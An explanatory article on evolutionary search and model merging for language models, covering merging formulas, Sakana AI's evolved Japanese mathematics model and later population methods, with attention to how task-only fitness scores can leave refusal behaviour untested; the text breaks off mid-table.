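# Evolutionary search over language-model weights and prompts, model merging, and their effects on safety

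## How evolutionary search, model merging and refusal training work

Evolutionary search improves something by making many variants, scoring them, and using the scores to build the next round. Engineers have used it on numerical problems since the 1970s. With a large language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting one word fragment after another), the search can vary the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It can also vary the recipe for combining several existing models into one, or the prompt, the text placed before a user's request. Combining trained models without further gradient training is called model merging, and it is now common. Song and Zheng (2026) report in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that merged models made up a notable share of the top entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable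 models.

Most chat models that companies release are also trained to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. An evolutionary search that scores its variants only on a task such as school mathematics does not measure whether they still decline these requests, so it may select a model that no longer does.

### The loop of variation, scoring and selection

Evolutionary search starts from one or a few candidates. It makes variants by adding noise, changing a setting or crossing two candidates, and the variants in one round form the population. A scoring function gives each variant a fitness score, often the share of benchmark questions it answers correctly. Selection can mean keeping only the best few variants, or letting every variant contribute to the next round in proportion to its score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes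 the classical form similarly, as perturbing candidates, recombining them according to fitness, and repeating until a stopping condition is met.

Evolutionary search can find a good setting for a merging recipe without anyone knowing why it works. Suppose the recipe has one setting, the share α of model A in a blend of models A and B. In this invented example, the first round tries α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which score 41, 52 and 47. The next round tries values near the better two, such as 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7, and α = 0.6 scores 56.

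In gradient training, backpropagation computes, for every weight at once, how a small change in that weight would change the error, and an optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. This requires a differentiable measure of error and enough memory to hold the intermediate results. Evolutionary search only requires running each variant and scoring its output, but it gets less information from each evaluation, because a fitness evaluation returns one number for a whole variant while a gradient has one entry per weight. Song and Zheng note that a merging search may need hundreds of candidate evaluations, and each requires running at least part of a benchmark.

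Reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based way to train on a score, samples several answers from one model and raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Evolution strategies (ES) instead add random noise to several copies of the model's weights, score each copy and move the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Qiu and colleagues have every noisy copy answer deterministically, so that differences in score come from the weights and not from random sampling.

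When the search varies the merging recipe, it leaves the parent models' weights unchanged and decides only how to mix them. Song and Zheng write the problem as finding the recipe r that maximizes F(Merge(r)), where F is the fitness and r lists which models to merge, how much of each goes into every layer, and sometimes the order in which the layers run. For two models of 70 billion parameters, the recipe has hundreds of mixing numbers and some discrete choices, which is a far smaller space to search than the weights. The company Sakana AI searched for recipes with CMA-ES, an algorithm that uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide where to sample more densely. Some merging methods learn the mixing numbers by gradient descent, but the order of the layers is a discrete choice and has no derivative.

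Searching over prompts leaves the model's weights unchanged. Text is discrete, so gradient descent has no obvious way to take a small step through it, and many commercial models don't expose gradients anyway. The search instead creates variants by swapping, recombining or rewriting passages. In some systems, a language model does the rewriting after reading where the last prompt failed. Deleting an evolved prompt restores the old behaviour, whereas reversing changes to the weights requires a saved copy of the old ones.

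"Self-evolving" often describes a model that generates or grades its own training examples and then updates its weights by gradient descent. This is gradient-based self-training rather than evolutionary search, because it does not select among a population of variants by score.

### Task vectors and four ways to merge

Merging methods mostly work on differences between models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtracted the weights of the base model it started from, and called the result a task vector:

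τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, and τ is a list of the same length. Adding τ to the base model's weights gives the fine-tuned model's weights, and adding half of τ gives weights halfway between the two.

Simple arithmetic with task vectors can add or remove a behaviour that matters for safety. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small, early language model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

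Weighted averaging, the simplest merge, takes n fine-tuned models and mixing weights α that sum to one:

θ_merged = α_1·θ_1 + α_2·θ_2 + … + α_n·θ_n

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, popularized the version with equal weights. If all the models share one base, averaging amounts to adding α_1·τ_1 + … + α_n·τ_n to that base. An equal average of two models therefore applies half of each task vector. Task arithmetic drops the requirement that the weights sum to one:

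θ_merged = θ_base + λ·(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n)

Developers choose the scaling factor λ by trying values on held-out data, and they can give each task vector its own factor, including a negative one.

Both methods work less well when task vectors interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two kinds of interference. Small, irrelevant changes to a weight in some models dilute a large, important change to the same weight in another, and changes of opposite sign cancel. To reduce the first, TIES keeps only the largest k% of entries in each task vector by absolute size and sets the rest to zero. To reduce the second, it elects a sign for each parameter by adding up the surviving entries and taking the sign of the sum. It then averages only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign, and adds λ times the result to the base model. The election depends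 on the size of the entries as well as their number, so Song and Zheng's description of it as a majority vote is not quite right. With entries of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, for example, the elected sign is negative.

Yadav and colleagues found that trimming all but the top 20% of entries preserved performance across eleven task-specific models. The advantage of TIES over plain task arithmetic is less settled, and evidently does not carry over to every set of models. With fixed settings and no validation data, TIES averaged 74.4 on the language model T5-large, compared with 73.5 for task arithmetic, but only 69.7 on the smaller T5-base, compared with 73.2. The separately fine-tuned models scored 88.8 and 82.8, respectively. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged, while TIES stayed close to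 the base model's performance.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", trims at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1−p). The expected value of an entry is then

p·0 + (1−p)·δ/(1−p) = δ

so on average nothing changes. They report that DARE could remove 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss on the tasks they measured, and that dropping 30% or 40% without the rescaling noticeably hurt. DARE is a preparatory step: after it, one still merges the thinned vectors by averaging, task arithmetic or TIES.

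An unchanged average still leaves noise. The variance of each entry after DARE is δ²·p/(1−p), which at p = 0.9 means a standard deviation three times the size of the entry itself. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) turns this into a prediction of the damage. To second order, the expected KL divergence between the model with the full task vector and the model with the thinned one is

½ · p/(1−p) · Σ F_i·δ_i²

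where p is again the drop rate and F_i, the Fisher information, measures how strongly a nudge to weight i shifts the model's output probabilities. The square explains why DARE needs small changes. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moves weights by no more than about 0.002, whereas continued pre-training can move them by around 0.03, and there DARE failed. Fifteen times the movement means 225 times the predicted damage if F stays the same. There is a catch for safety here, because F depends on the prompts over which one computes it. A weight that hardly matters for mathematics may matter a great deal for a reply to a harmful request, and Yu and colleagues tested their merged chat models on instruction following, mathematics and code.

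### Two task vectors worked through

An example with three parameters shows how the methods differ. Suppose fine-tuning changed model A's parameters by τ_A = (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) and model B's by τ_B = (0.1, 0.8, −0.5).

Averaging the two models moves the first parameter by (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, and the other two by 0.2 and −0.2. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 moves each parameter twice as far.

If TIES keeps the two largest entries of each vector by magnitude, A becomes (0.6, −0.4, 0) and B becomes (0, 0.8, −0.5). The sums are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, so the elected signs are plus, plus, minus. TIES drops A's −0.4 because its sign differs from the elected one. Each parameter then has one nonzero value, which the mean leaves unchanged because it ignores zeros.

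With p = 0.5, DARE doubles the entries that survive. If the coin tosses keep the first and third entries of A and the second of B, the thinned vectors are (1.2, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1.6, 0), and their average is (0.6, 0.8, 0.1). The opposite tosses give (0, −0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, −1.0), with an average of (0.1, −0.4, −0.5). The mean of the two outcomes is the plain average, consistent with the formula, though each outcome differs considerably from it. A real layer sums over thousands of weights, so much of the noise cancels.

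| Change to the base model | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_A | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| τ_B | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Averaging | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| TIES, top two entries, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| DARE then averaging, one draw | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| DARE then averaging, opposite draw | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Suppose A is the model with refusal training, and its −0.4 is one of the changes that training made. Averaging gives the merged parameter the same sign as B's. TIES removes A's contribution to it entirely, and DARE keeps or drops that contribution at random. None of the formulas distinguishes a refusal update from any other update.

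### Why the parents usually need a common base

All of these formulas pair weights by position, parameter 1 of A with parameter 1 of B. That makes sense only if weights in the same position have the same function in both models. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect two networks that started from different random weights to have their units in the same order.

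Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy a function that both compute, as a small example shows. In network A, hidden unit 1 passes on x when x is positive, hidden unit 2 does the same for y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B computes the same function, but its hidden units are in the opposite order, so its output weights are −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. After averaging, each hidden unit receives half of x plus half of y, and both output weights are zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

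Fine-tuning from one base model mostly avoids the problem, because pre-training has already assigned the units their jobs. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as part of the explanation for why such models are easier to join by a straight line in weight space. Wortsman and colleagues describe the same thing as a landscape in which height is error: models fine-tuned from one start often appear to lie in a single low basin, so a point between two of them is low as well. Song and Zheng add a bound. The loss of an equal average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most

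(S/8) · ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

where S limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Parents from one base tend to sit close together, which keeps the bound small. S is hard to pin down for a model with billions of weights, so the formula gives a direction more than a forecast.

Models fine-tuned from the same base can still merge badly. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can move a model out of the shared basin. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) documents merges of same-base models that collapse, and links the collapse to incompatible internal representations of the tasks rather than conflicts between individual parameters. If so, sign elections would not prevent it. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that models merged better when their fine-tuning examples covered things the base model already knew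 well.

### How refusal gets into a model, and how to measure it

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues text and has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations in which harmful requests are refused, using gradient descent to raise the probability of those refusals. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model, then trains the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The preferred reply is a refusal if the request is harmful, and a helpful answer if the request only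 sounds dangerous, such as how to kill weeds between paving stones. A model trained on too few examples of the second kind tends to refuse too much.

Refusal training changes the weights, and that change is mixed in with everything else that fine-tuning did. Its place in a merge depends on the parents' ancestry. If every parent descends from the same chat model, refusal is already part of θ_base, and the task vectors contain only later changes. If the parents descend from a raw pre-trained model and only one of them had safety training, refusal is in that parent's task vector alone, and an equal average of two parents applies half of it. Halving the vector can reduce refusals sharply or barely at all, so the effect has to be tested.

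Evaluators use three measures:

- refusal rate = harmful requests declined ÷ harmful requests asked
- harmful-response rate = harmful requests that got usable harmful content ÷ harmful requests asked
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined ÷ harmless requests asked

The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate don't have to add up to 100%. Given 200 harmful requests, a model might refuse 150, answer 30 with something dangerous, and reply to the other 20 with nonsense or a harmless evasion. Its refusal rate would be 75% and its harmful-response rate 15%. The distinction is particularly important for merged models because a bad merge can damage a model's fluency, which lowers its refusal rate without making it more useful to anyone with bad intentions.

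Grading also introduces errors. The simplest grader searches each reply for phrases like "I can't help with that", so it mistakes a reply that apologizes and then complies for a refusal. Many evaluators now use a second language model to judge the replies, which catches more of these cases but still makes mistakes. Sampling error matters too. If a model refuses 75% of 200 requests, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a drop to 71% after a merge could easily be chance. The refusal rate also depends on the choice of requests, because a model that declines a blunt request may comply with the same one inside a story. A before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if the parent and child models face the same requests, system prompt and grader.

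### What a task-only fitness leaves free

Suppose fitness is accuracy on mathematics, and two variants both score 80%. One refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses 40%. They have the same fitness, so their refusal rates don't affect which one the search selects.

A quality that the selection does not score does not necessarily get worse. Wortsman and colleagues tested ways of averaging 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images and text. Their "greedy soup" adds copies to the average one at a time, best first, and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs does not fall. It reached 81.03% on ImageNet, against 79.97% for an average of all 72. On five sets of unusual images not used in the selection, both averages beat the best single copy, which scored 47.83%, but the greedy soup improved less, reaching 50.75% against 51.45% for the average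 of all 72.

Refusing can lower a model's benchmark score, and the search then selects against refusal instead of being neutral about it. Suppose a starting model wrongly declines 2% of the questions in a benchmark, perhaps chemistry word problems that mention poisons. A variant that declines nothing could gain up to two points, and that gain would raise its fitness as much as two points from better reasoning.

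Gradient-based fine-tuning on a narrow task has a similar blind spot. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CLIP on eight image tasks, average accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. But evolutionary search does make one remedy easy. Fitness needs no derivative, so a developer can put the safety measures straight into it:

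F = task accuracy − w·(harmful-response rate) − v·(over-refusal rate)

Both penalties are needed because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero. Song and Zheng prefer to keep the objectives separate. The search then keeps every variant that no other variant beats on all objectives, and a person chooses among them at the end. Either way, someone has to run the harmful requests on every variant in every round, which adds to evaluation, already the part of the search that takes the most compute. The search can also overfit to a fixed list of such requests, as it can to any other benchmark.

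## Sakana AI's search for merging recipes

The best-known search for merging recipes used a fitness function with no safety term. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), working at the Japanese company Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Some open models were good at mathematics and others at Japanese, but none did well at both. The team first tried to merge such models by hand but found no good recipe until they used an evolutionary algorithm, according to the company's announcement (Sakana AI, 2024). Their preprint, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, appeared in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version with more experiments in January 2025.

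### Blending weights and rerouting layers

Akiba and colleagues searched in two spaces. In parameter space, the search blends the parents' weights, and the child has the same size and architecture as each parent. They used DARE with TIES, which thin out task vectors and resolve sign conflicts. Each parent has two settings, which can differ from layer to layer: a weight, which scales its task vector, and a density, the share of the vector's entries kept after thinning. Three parents with 32 layers each would have 3 × 2 × 32 = 192 settings, plus a few for the input and output embeddings.

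In data flow space, the search leaves the parents' weights unchanged and varies the path that tokens take through the layers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which processes the previous layer's output. The search builds a new stack from the parents' layers, so a token might pass through most of model A, then a few layers of model B, then a layer of A again.

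With 64 layers to choose from, a path of 60 steps and the option to skip a step, there are 65^60 possible paths, or about 10^109. Early trials suggested that some orders, particularly those that repeat or shuffle earlier layers, can hurt performance, so Akiba and colleagues restricted the choice. They lined up all of A's layers followed by all of B's, repeated that line three times, and let the search switch each of the resulting 192 slots on or off. Suppose each parent has only three layers, and the line repeats twice:

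A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3

Switching on slots 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 gives the path A1, A2, A3, B2, A3. With 192 slots, there are still about 6 × 10^57 paths.

When a layer from B follows a layer from A, its inputs differ from those it received in B. The search therefore also sets a scaling factor W_ij for each jump from layer i to layer j. In a later experiment with models of 13 billion parameters, a merge scored 34.0% with these factors and 26.4% without them, below the 31.2% that one of its parents scored.

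### How CMA-ES finds a recipe

Both searches used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over recipes and moves and reshapes it in every generation:

1. **Sample.** Draw K recipes x = m + σ·z, where z comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The list m holds the current best guess for every setting, σ is the overall step size, and C describes which settings tend to rise or fall together.
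2. **Rank.** Build the K merged models, score them and put them in order.
3. **Shift the mean.** Replace m with a weighted average of the better recipes, with the most weight on the best.
4. **Adapt.** Stretch C along the directions in which the better recipes lay. Increase σ if recent shifts of the mean pointed the same way, and reduce it if they cancelled out.

The covariance matrix is useful because merge settings interact. If a higher density for one parent helps only when its weight falls, the good recipes lie along a slanted line. A search that varied the two settings independently would spend most of its samples away from that line, whereas CMA-ES learns to sample along it. CMA-ES also uses only the ranking of the candidates, so any score that can rank them will work.

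Learning the slant gets harder as the number of settings grows, because C has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries for n settings. That is 21 entries for six settings and 300 for 24, but about 2.5 × 10^19 for the individual weights of a model with seven billion parameters. *CMA-ES*, in the documentation of the optimization library Gradient-Free-Optimizers, describes the method as the usual default for up to about 100 dimensions, so a merging recipe with a few dozen settings is well within range.

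In parameter space, Akiba and colleagues started every setting at 0.5 with σ = 1/6, so the range from 0 to 1 lay within three standard deviations of the starting point. For n settings, the population size was 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, or nine when n is six. At that size, a budget of 1,000 trials allows about 111 generations, which is consistent with the 100 to 150 that Sakana AI mentions.

Evolutionary search was less suited to the data-flow problem, which had 192 switches and up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 scaling factors. Akiba and colleagues therefore used a population of 128 for 100 generations and scored each candidate on batches of 200 questions. They also biased the starting point towards model A's layers so that the first candidates would behave much like A instead of producing nonsense.

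### The Japanese mathematics model

The parents were a general Japanese model, Shisa Gamma 7B, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B. All three derive from the pre-trained base model Mistral-7B-v0.1.

The final test was the Japanese part of MGSM, which consists of 250 translated questions from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in English. To measure each recipe's fitness, Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 questions in that test set. They did not use the GSM8K training set because open mathematics models had already trained on it, which made accurate evaluation impossible. An answer counted as correct if its last number was right and a language detector classified the reasoning as Japanese. Scoring 1,000 recipes this way required generating more than a million answers. The recipe with the highest fitness produced the final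 model.

The table gives accuracy on the Japanese test and the average on the Japanese Language Model Evaluation Harness (JP-LMEH), a suite of nine tasks.

| Model | How it came about | Japanese mathematics, % | JP-LMEH average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B | parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B | parent | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B | parent | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Parameter-space child, 7B | evolved from all three parents | 52.0 | 70.5 |
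| Data-flow child, 10B | evolved from Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Hybrid child, 10B | evolved from the parameter-space child and Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| TIES merge, 7B | settings from a well-known guide, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES merge, 7B | settings from a well-known guide, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent, 7B | WizardMath trained on the fitness data | 43.2 | 55.9 |

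The parameter-space child answered 130 of the 250 questions correctly (52%) and the best parent answered 75 (30%), a gap too wide to be sampling error. The hybrid answered only eight more questions correctly than the parameter-space child, which could be chance. Akiba and colleagues also made a DARE-TIES merge of the same parents, using settings from a well-known guide to merging. It scored 35.2%, so about 17 of the 22 points gained over the best parent came from the choice of settings.

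The model that Akiba and colleagues reported uses a much simpler recipe than the method allows. It treats each parent as one layer, so the recipe has just six numbers, a weight and a density for each of the three parents. They also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they put down to the small dataset. The evolved weights were similar for all three parents and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplifies the parents' changes instead of averaging them. The density was far higher for the Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, which means the merge dropped a smaller share of its changes. Shisa Gamma is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Japanese model, whose developers had trained Mistral further on 100 billion tokens. Yu and colleagues had found that DARE works poorly when changes are that large, and the higher density apparently compensated for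 this.

Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 questions. The best fine-tuned model scored 43.2%, and general Japanese scores often fell, in one case from 56.5 to 37.5. These results favour merging, but the comparison controls for data but not compute. Fine-tuning ran for three epochs at each of three learning rates, while the search generated a million answers.

Adding up to eight irrelevant parent models, including a German, a Korean and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%. A perfect search could have given these models almost no weight and lost very little, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of tuning 22 settings instead of six. Two 13-billion-parameter models scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and merging them in parameter space produced a model that scored 31.2%.

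The same method produced a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Akiba and colleagues merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and left the image-processing part unchanged. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. On 500 Japanese questions about photographs, LLaVA scored 14.3 and the merged model scored 19.7. On 50 harder questions about Japanese scenes and objects, LLaVA scored 41.1 and the merged model scored 51.2. A TIES merge without search scored 16.0 and 46.5 on the two sets, so ordinary merging accounted for about half of the gain on the harder set.

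### What the fitness rewarded

The fitness function gave credit only to answers that were written in Japanese and whose last number was correct. The language requirement explains part of the result. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English, so weak arithmetic can't be the main reason it scores 18.4% in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues examined questions that the 13-billion-parameter data-flow merged model solved and its mathematics parent did not. Commonly, the parent had either reasoned correctly but answered in English, or misunderstood the Japanese question or made a reasoning error.

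The data-flow search also skipped layer 30 of that parent, and removing that layer alone from the parent raised its score from 8% to 10%. Akiba and colleagues conclude that the search can find layers that are redundant or harmful for a specific task. The limit to a specific task matters for safety, because the search could also skip a layer that refusal depended on if that layer slightly lowered the mathematics score.

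Some abilities that the fitness function did not measure improved, while others declined. Compared with Shisa Gamma, the model merged in parameter space rose from 73.9 to 89.5 on JSQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, and fell from 72.1 to 65.7 on JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Sakana AI presents the higher JP-LMEH average as a surprise because the search did not target these benchmarks, but one of the nine tasks, MGSM, uses the same kind of problem as the fitness data. MGSM accounts for about half of the improvement in the average over Shisa Gamma. Without it, the average rises from 70.6 to 73.1, a smaller gain.

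Akiba and colleagues report no refusal rates, harmful-response rates or toxicity scores for the merged models or their parents, so readers cannot tell whether merging weakened any safeguards or whether the parents had any. The parents' shared base model was only pre-trained, so any refusals would have had to come from the parents' own fine-tuning. School mathematics problems rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so the fitness measure probably did not select for or against refusal. If so, any change in refusal was a side effect of how the six settings altered the relevant weights.

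The developers' paper lists as a limitation that the study "does not encompass instruction fine-tuning or alignment". They conclude from this that outputs may be factually flawed, but not that they may be dangerous. They also saw responses that lacked logical coherence, which is unsurprising because fitness depended only on a response's final number and its language. They write that "further verification and refinement of the methodology may be necessary" for wide public use.

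The model cards, the descriptions that accompany the downloads, are stricter. On the card for the main model, *EvoLLM-JP-v1-7B*, Sakana AI calls the model an "experimental prototype", releases it for "research and development purposes only" and rules out commercial and mission-critical use. The card contains no safety evaluation. Its sample code includes a Japanese system prompt that tells the model it is a helpful, unbiased and uncensored assistant. A developer who copied the sample would start with an instruction that, if anything, discourages refusal.

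Sakana AI did carefully track one inherited property, the licence. WizardMath has a non-commercial research licence, so Sakana AI released the main child under the same terms. It then evolved a second model, *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B*, replacing WizardMath with a permissively licensed mathematics parent. This model scored 52.4% on the Japanese test and carries the Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card still advises against commercial use, although the licence permits it.

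### mergekit and Optuna Hub

Sakana AI published its models and results but not its search algorithm, according to *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (Goddard, 2024). Charles Goddard wrote mergekit, a popular open-source toolkit for merging, and in April 2024 he and his colleagues at Arcee AI added an evolutionary mode to it. This mode can merge models of about seven billion parameters on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

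In Arcee AI's *mergekit-evolve*, the user lists the parent models, a merging method and the tasks to score, and CMA-ES searches for the merge settings. The documentation describes an option called layer granularity, which controls how many layers share the same settings. With 32 layers in groups of eight, three parents and two settings per parent, the recipe has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 settings. By default the search stops after roughly 100 merges, a tenth of the number in Sakana AI's search. The population formula that Akiba and colleagues used gives 13 candidates per generation for 24 settings, so 100 merges allow fewer than eight generations.

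Goddard gives an example of adding a neglected behaviour to the score. Merged models often fail to follow any one prompt format consistently. When he merged by hand, he could correct this by varying the weights across layers, but an algorithm would do so only if the score included this behaviour. He therefore wrote a small extra task that checks whether the model ends its reply where it should, and gave it slightly less weight than the main task, a test of spatial reasoning.

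A developer could penalize harmful responses and over-refusal in the same way, because the scoring system accepts user-defined tasks and negative weights. Neither the documentation nor Goddard's tutorial includes such a task, so a user who follows the examples gets a search that scores only capability and format.

Optuna, an open-source project for tuning settings automatically, offers a second way to search for merging recipes. Its *Evolutionary LLM Merge Sampler* (2024) proposes a recipe, builds the merged model with mergekit and passes it to a scoring function that the user must write. The example runs 100 trials on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Again, the user has to supply any safety test.

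### Making the search cheaper

The obvious reason to leave safety tests out of the loop is the computation they would add. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that repeating the 1,000-trial search on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, would take well over a month. Their method cuts scoring computation about fifty-fold by running each candidate on only about 2% of the questions and estimating its performance on the rest.

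The estimate relies on item response theory, a statistical method from the scoring of school and university entrance exams. It gives the probability that model m answers question i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i·g_m + b_i))

where g_m is a list of the model's abilities, a_i describes which abilities the question requires, and b_i is its difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues fit the question values on public leaderboard results, and run each parent once on the full dataset to find its abilities. They then assume that a child's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents':

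g_child = c_A·g_A + c_B·g_B

Only c_A and c_B remain unknown, and a few of the child's answers are enough to estimate them. The basic estimator averages the child's observed accuracy on those questions with its predicted accuracy on the rest, weighting each by the number of questions. Suppose a child gets 60% of 20 questions right, and the formula predicts 52% on the other 980. The estimate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 52% ≈ 52.2%. A second version gives the observed answers more weight.

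Mencattini and colleagues report accuracy on Japanese GSM8K competitive with that of a model evolved on the full dataset. A complete run takes roughly one day on the same type of card, according to *Model Merging*. The method can also treat several tasks as separate objectives, as Song and Zheng recommend.

The assumption that a child's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents' is harder to accept for refusal. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference between weights can break this assumption, but say they need it only for merges that improve on the parents. A merge can improve at mathematics while its refusal rate falls sharply, though, and that rate need not be close to a weighted mixture of its parents' rates. A developer who wanted to include refusal in the fitness score would do better to test each child on the harmful requests directly, and using fifty times less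 compute to evaluate mathematics could free enough to do so. The software, described in *Mergenetic* (2025), is open source.

Other researchers reduce the number of candidate recipes they test. Song and Zheng's survey reports that Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next recipe, can match evolutionary search with markedly fewer evaluations. This works best when the recipe contains mixing weights but no discrete choices about layers. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a small generative model on pairs of better and worse recipes from earlier trials, then uses it to propose new ones.

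*Darwin Family* (2026) goes further and skips building most of the merged models. Its first phase filters the recipes with a proxy score that takes little compute, and its second phase builds models from the few that remain and tests them on benchmark questions. Refusal can be measured only in a running model, not from a recipe's list of settings, so safety tests can't start until the second phase, after the proxy has ruled out most of the recipes.

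EvoGM also uses the best children from each round as parents in the next, so losses that the score doesn't reflect can carry over and accumulate. Sakana AI's later systems, CycleQD and M2N2, also breed from their own offspring, but they deliberately keep a population of different models instead of a single winner.

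## Evolving a population of different models with CycleQD and M2N2

The search that produced EvoLLM-JP ended with a single model. Keeping only the best models becomes a problem when merged models are used as parents in later rounds, because a merge mostly combines abilities its parents already have. Suppose a population contains nine models that are good at coding and one that is mediocre at coding but is the only model able to query a database. If selection keeps the five best at coding, the database skill disappears, and merging the remaining models is unlikely to bring it back.

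*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) reports this kind of loss in small networks evolved from random weights to recognize handwritten digits. A plain genetic algorithm, which keeps the highest scorers, was run with and without merging. The version with merging did better for roughly the first 12,000 steps, then settled on a worse solution. Merging makes the models in a population more alike, and nothing in the algorithm counteracted that.

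Early scores can also poorly predict which models will prove useful. In *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 20 language models move through weight space, each drawn towards its own best earlier position and the best position any of them has found. The model that finished best often did not start as the best, so discarding low-scoring models early could have removed it.

### How CycleQD sorts and breeds models

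CycleQD, which Sakana AI presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is a quality-diversity method, meaning that it searches for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. It extends MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into grid cells by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* presents such collections as an alternative to building one ever-larger model.

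In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) made three experts by fine-tuning the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on writing Python, querying databases and carrying out tasks in a Linux shell. They then set up three grids, called archives, one for each skill. In the coding archive, a model's database and shell scores determine its cell, and its coding score determines whether it stays there. The other two archives swap these roles. Each axis has 15 bins, so an archive has 225 cells, each holding at most one model.

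The search draws two parents from one archive each generation, rotating through the coding, database and shell archives for 1,200 generations in total. Each child then competes for a cell in all three archives. Because of the rotation, the developer doesn't have to decide how to weight the three skills against each other.

Stronger models are only moderately more likely to become parents. CycleQD rescales each of a model's three scores to between 0.5 and 0.8 and multiplies them. A model that is best on all three gets 0.512 and one that is worst on all three gets 0.125, so the first is about four times as likely to be chosen.

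The child's task vector is a weighted average of its parents' task vectors:

τ_child = (ω_1·τ_1 + ω_2·τ_2) / (ω_1 + ω_2)

Both ω values come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.03. Kuroki and colleagues note that the method permits negative values, but with these settings they practically never occur, and each parent's share stays within a few percentage points of 50%.

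Averaging alone can only produce models that lie between the original experts in weight space. *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any merge whose shares are non-negative and sum to one, and the same holds for merges of merges. CycleQD therefore mutates each child. It uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix in the task vector into components, each with a direction and a strength, then multiplies the strengths by random factors and keeps the directions unchanged. As printed, the formula draws these factors from between 0 and 0.3, which would shrink every component, although Kuroki and colleagues describe the step as a perturbation.

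At the end, CycleQD merges the top model from each of its three archives, giving more weight to models with higher scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks this merged model solved.

| Model | Coding | Database | Shell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
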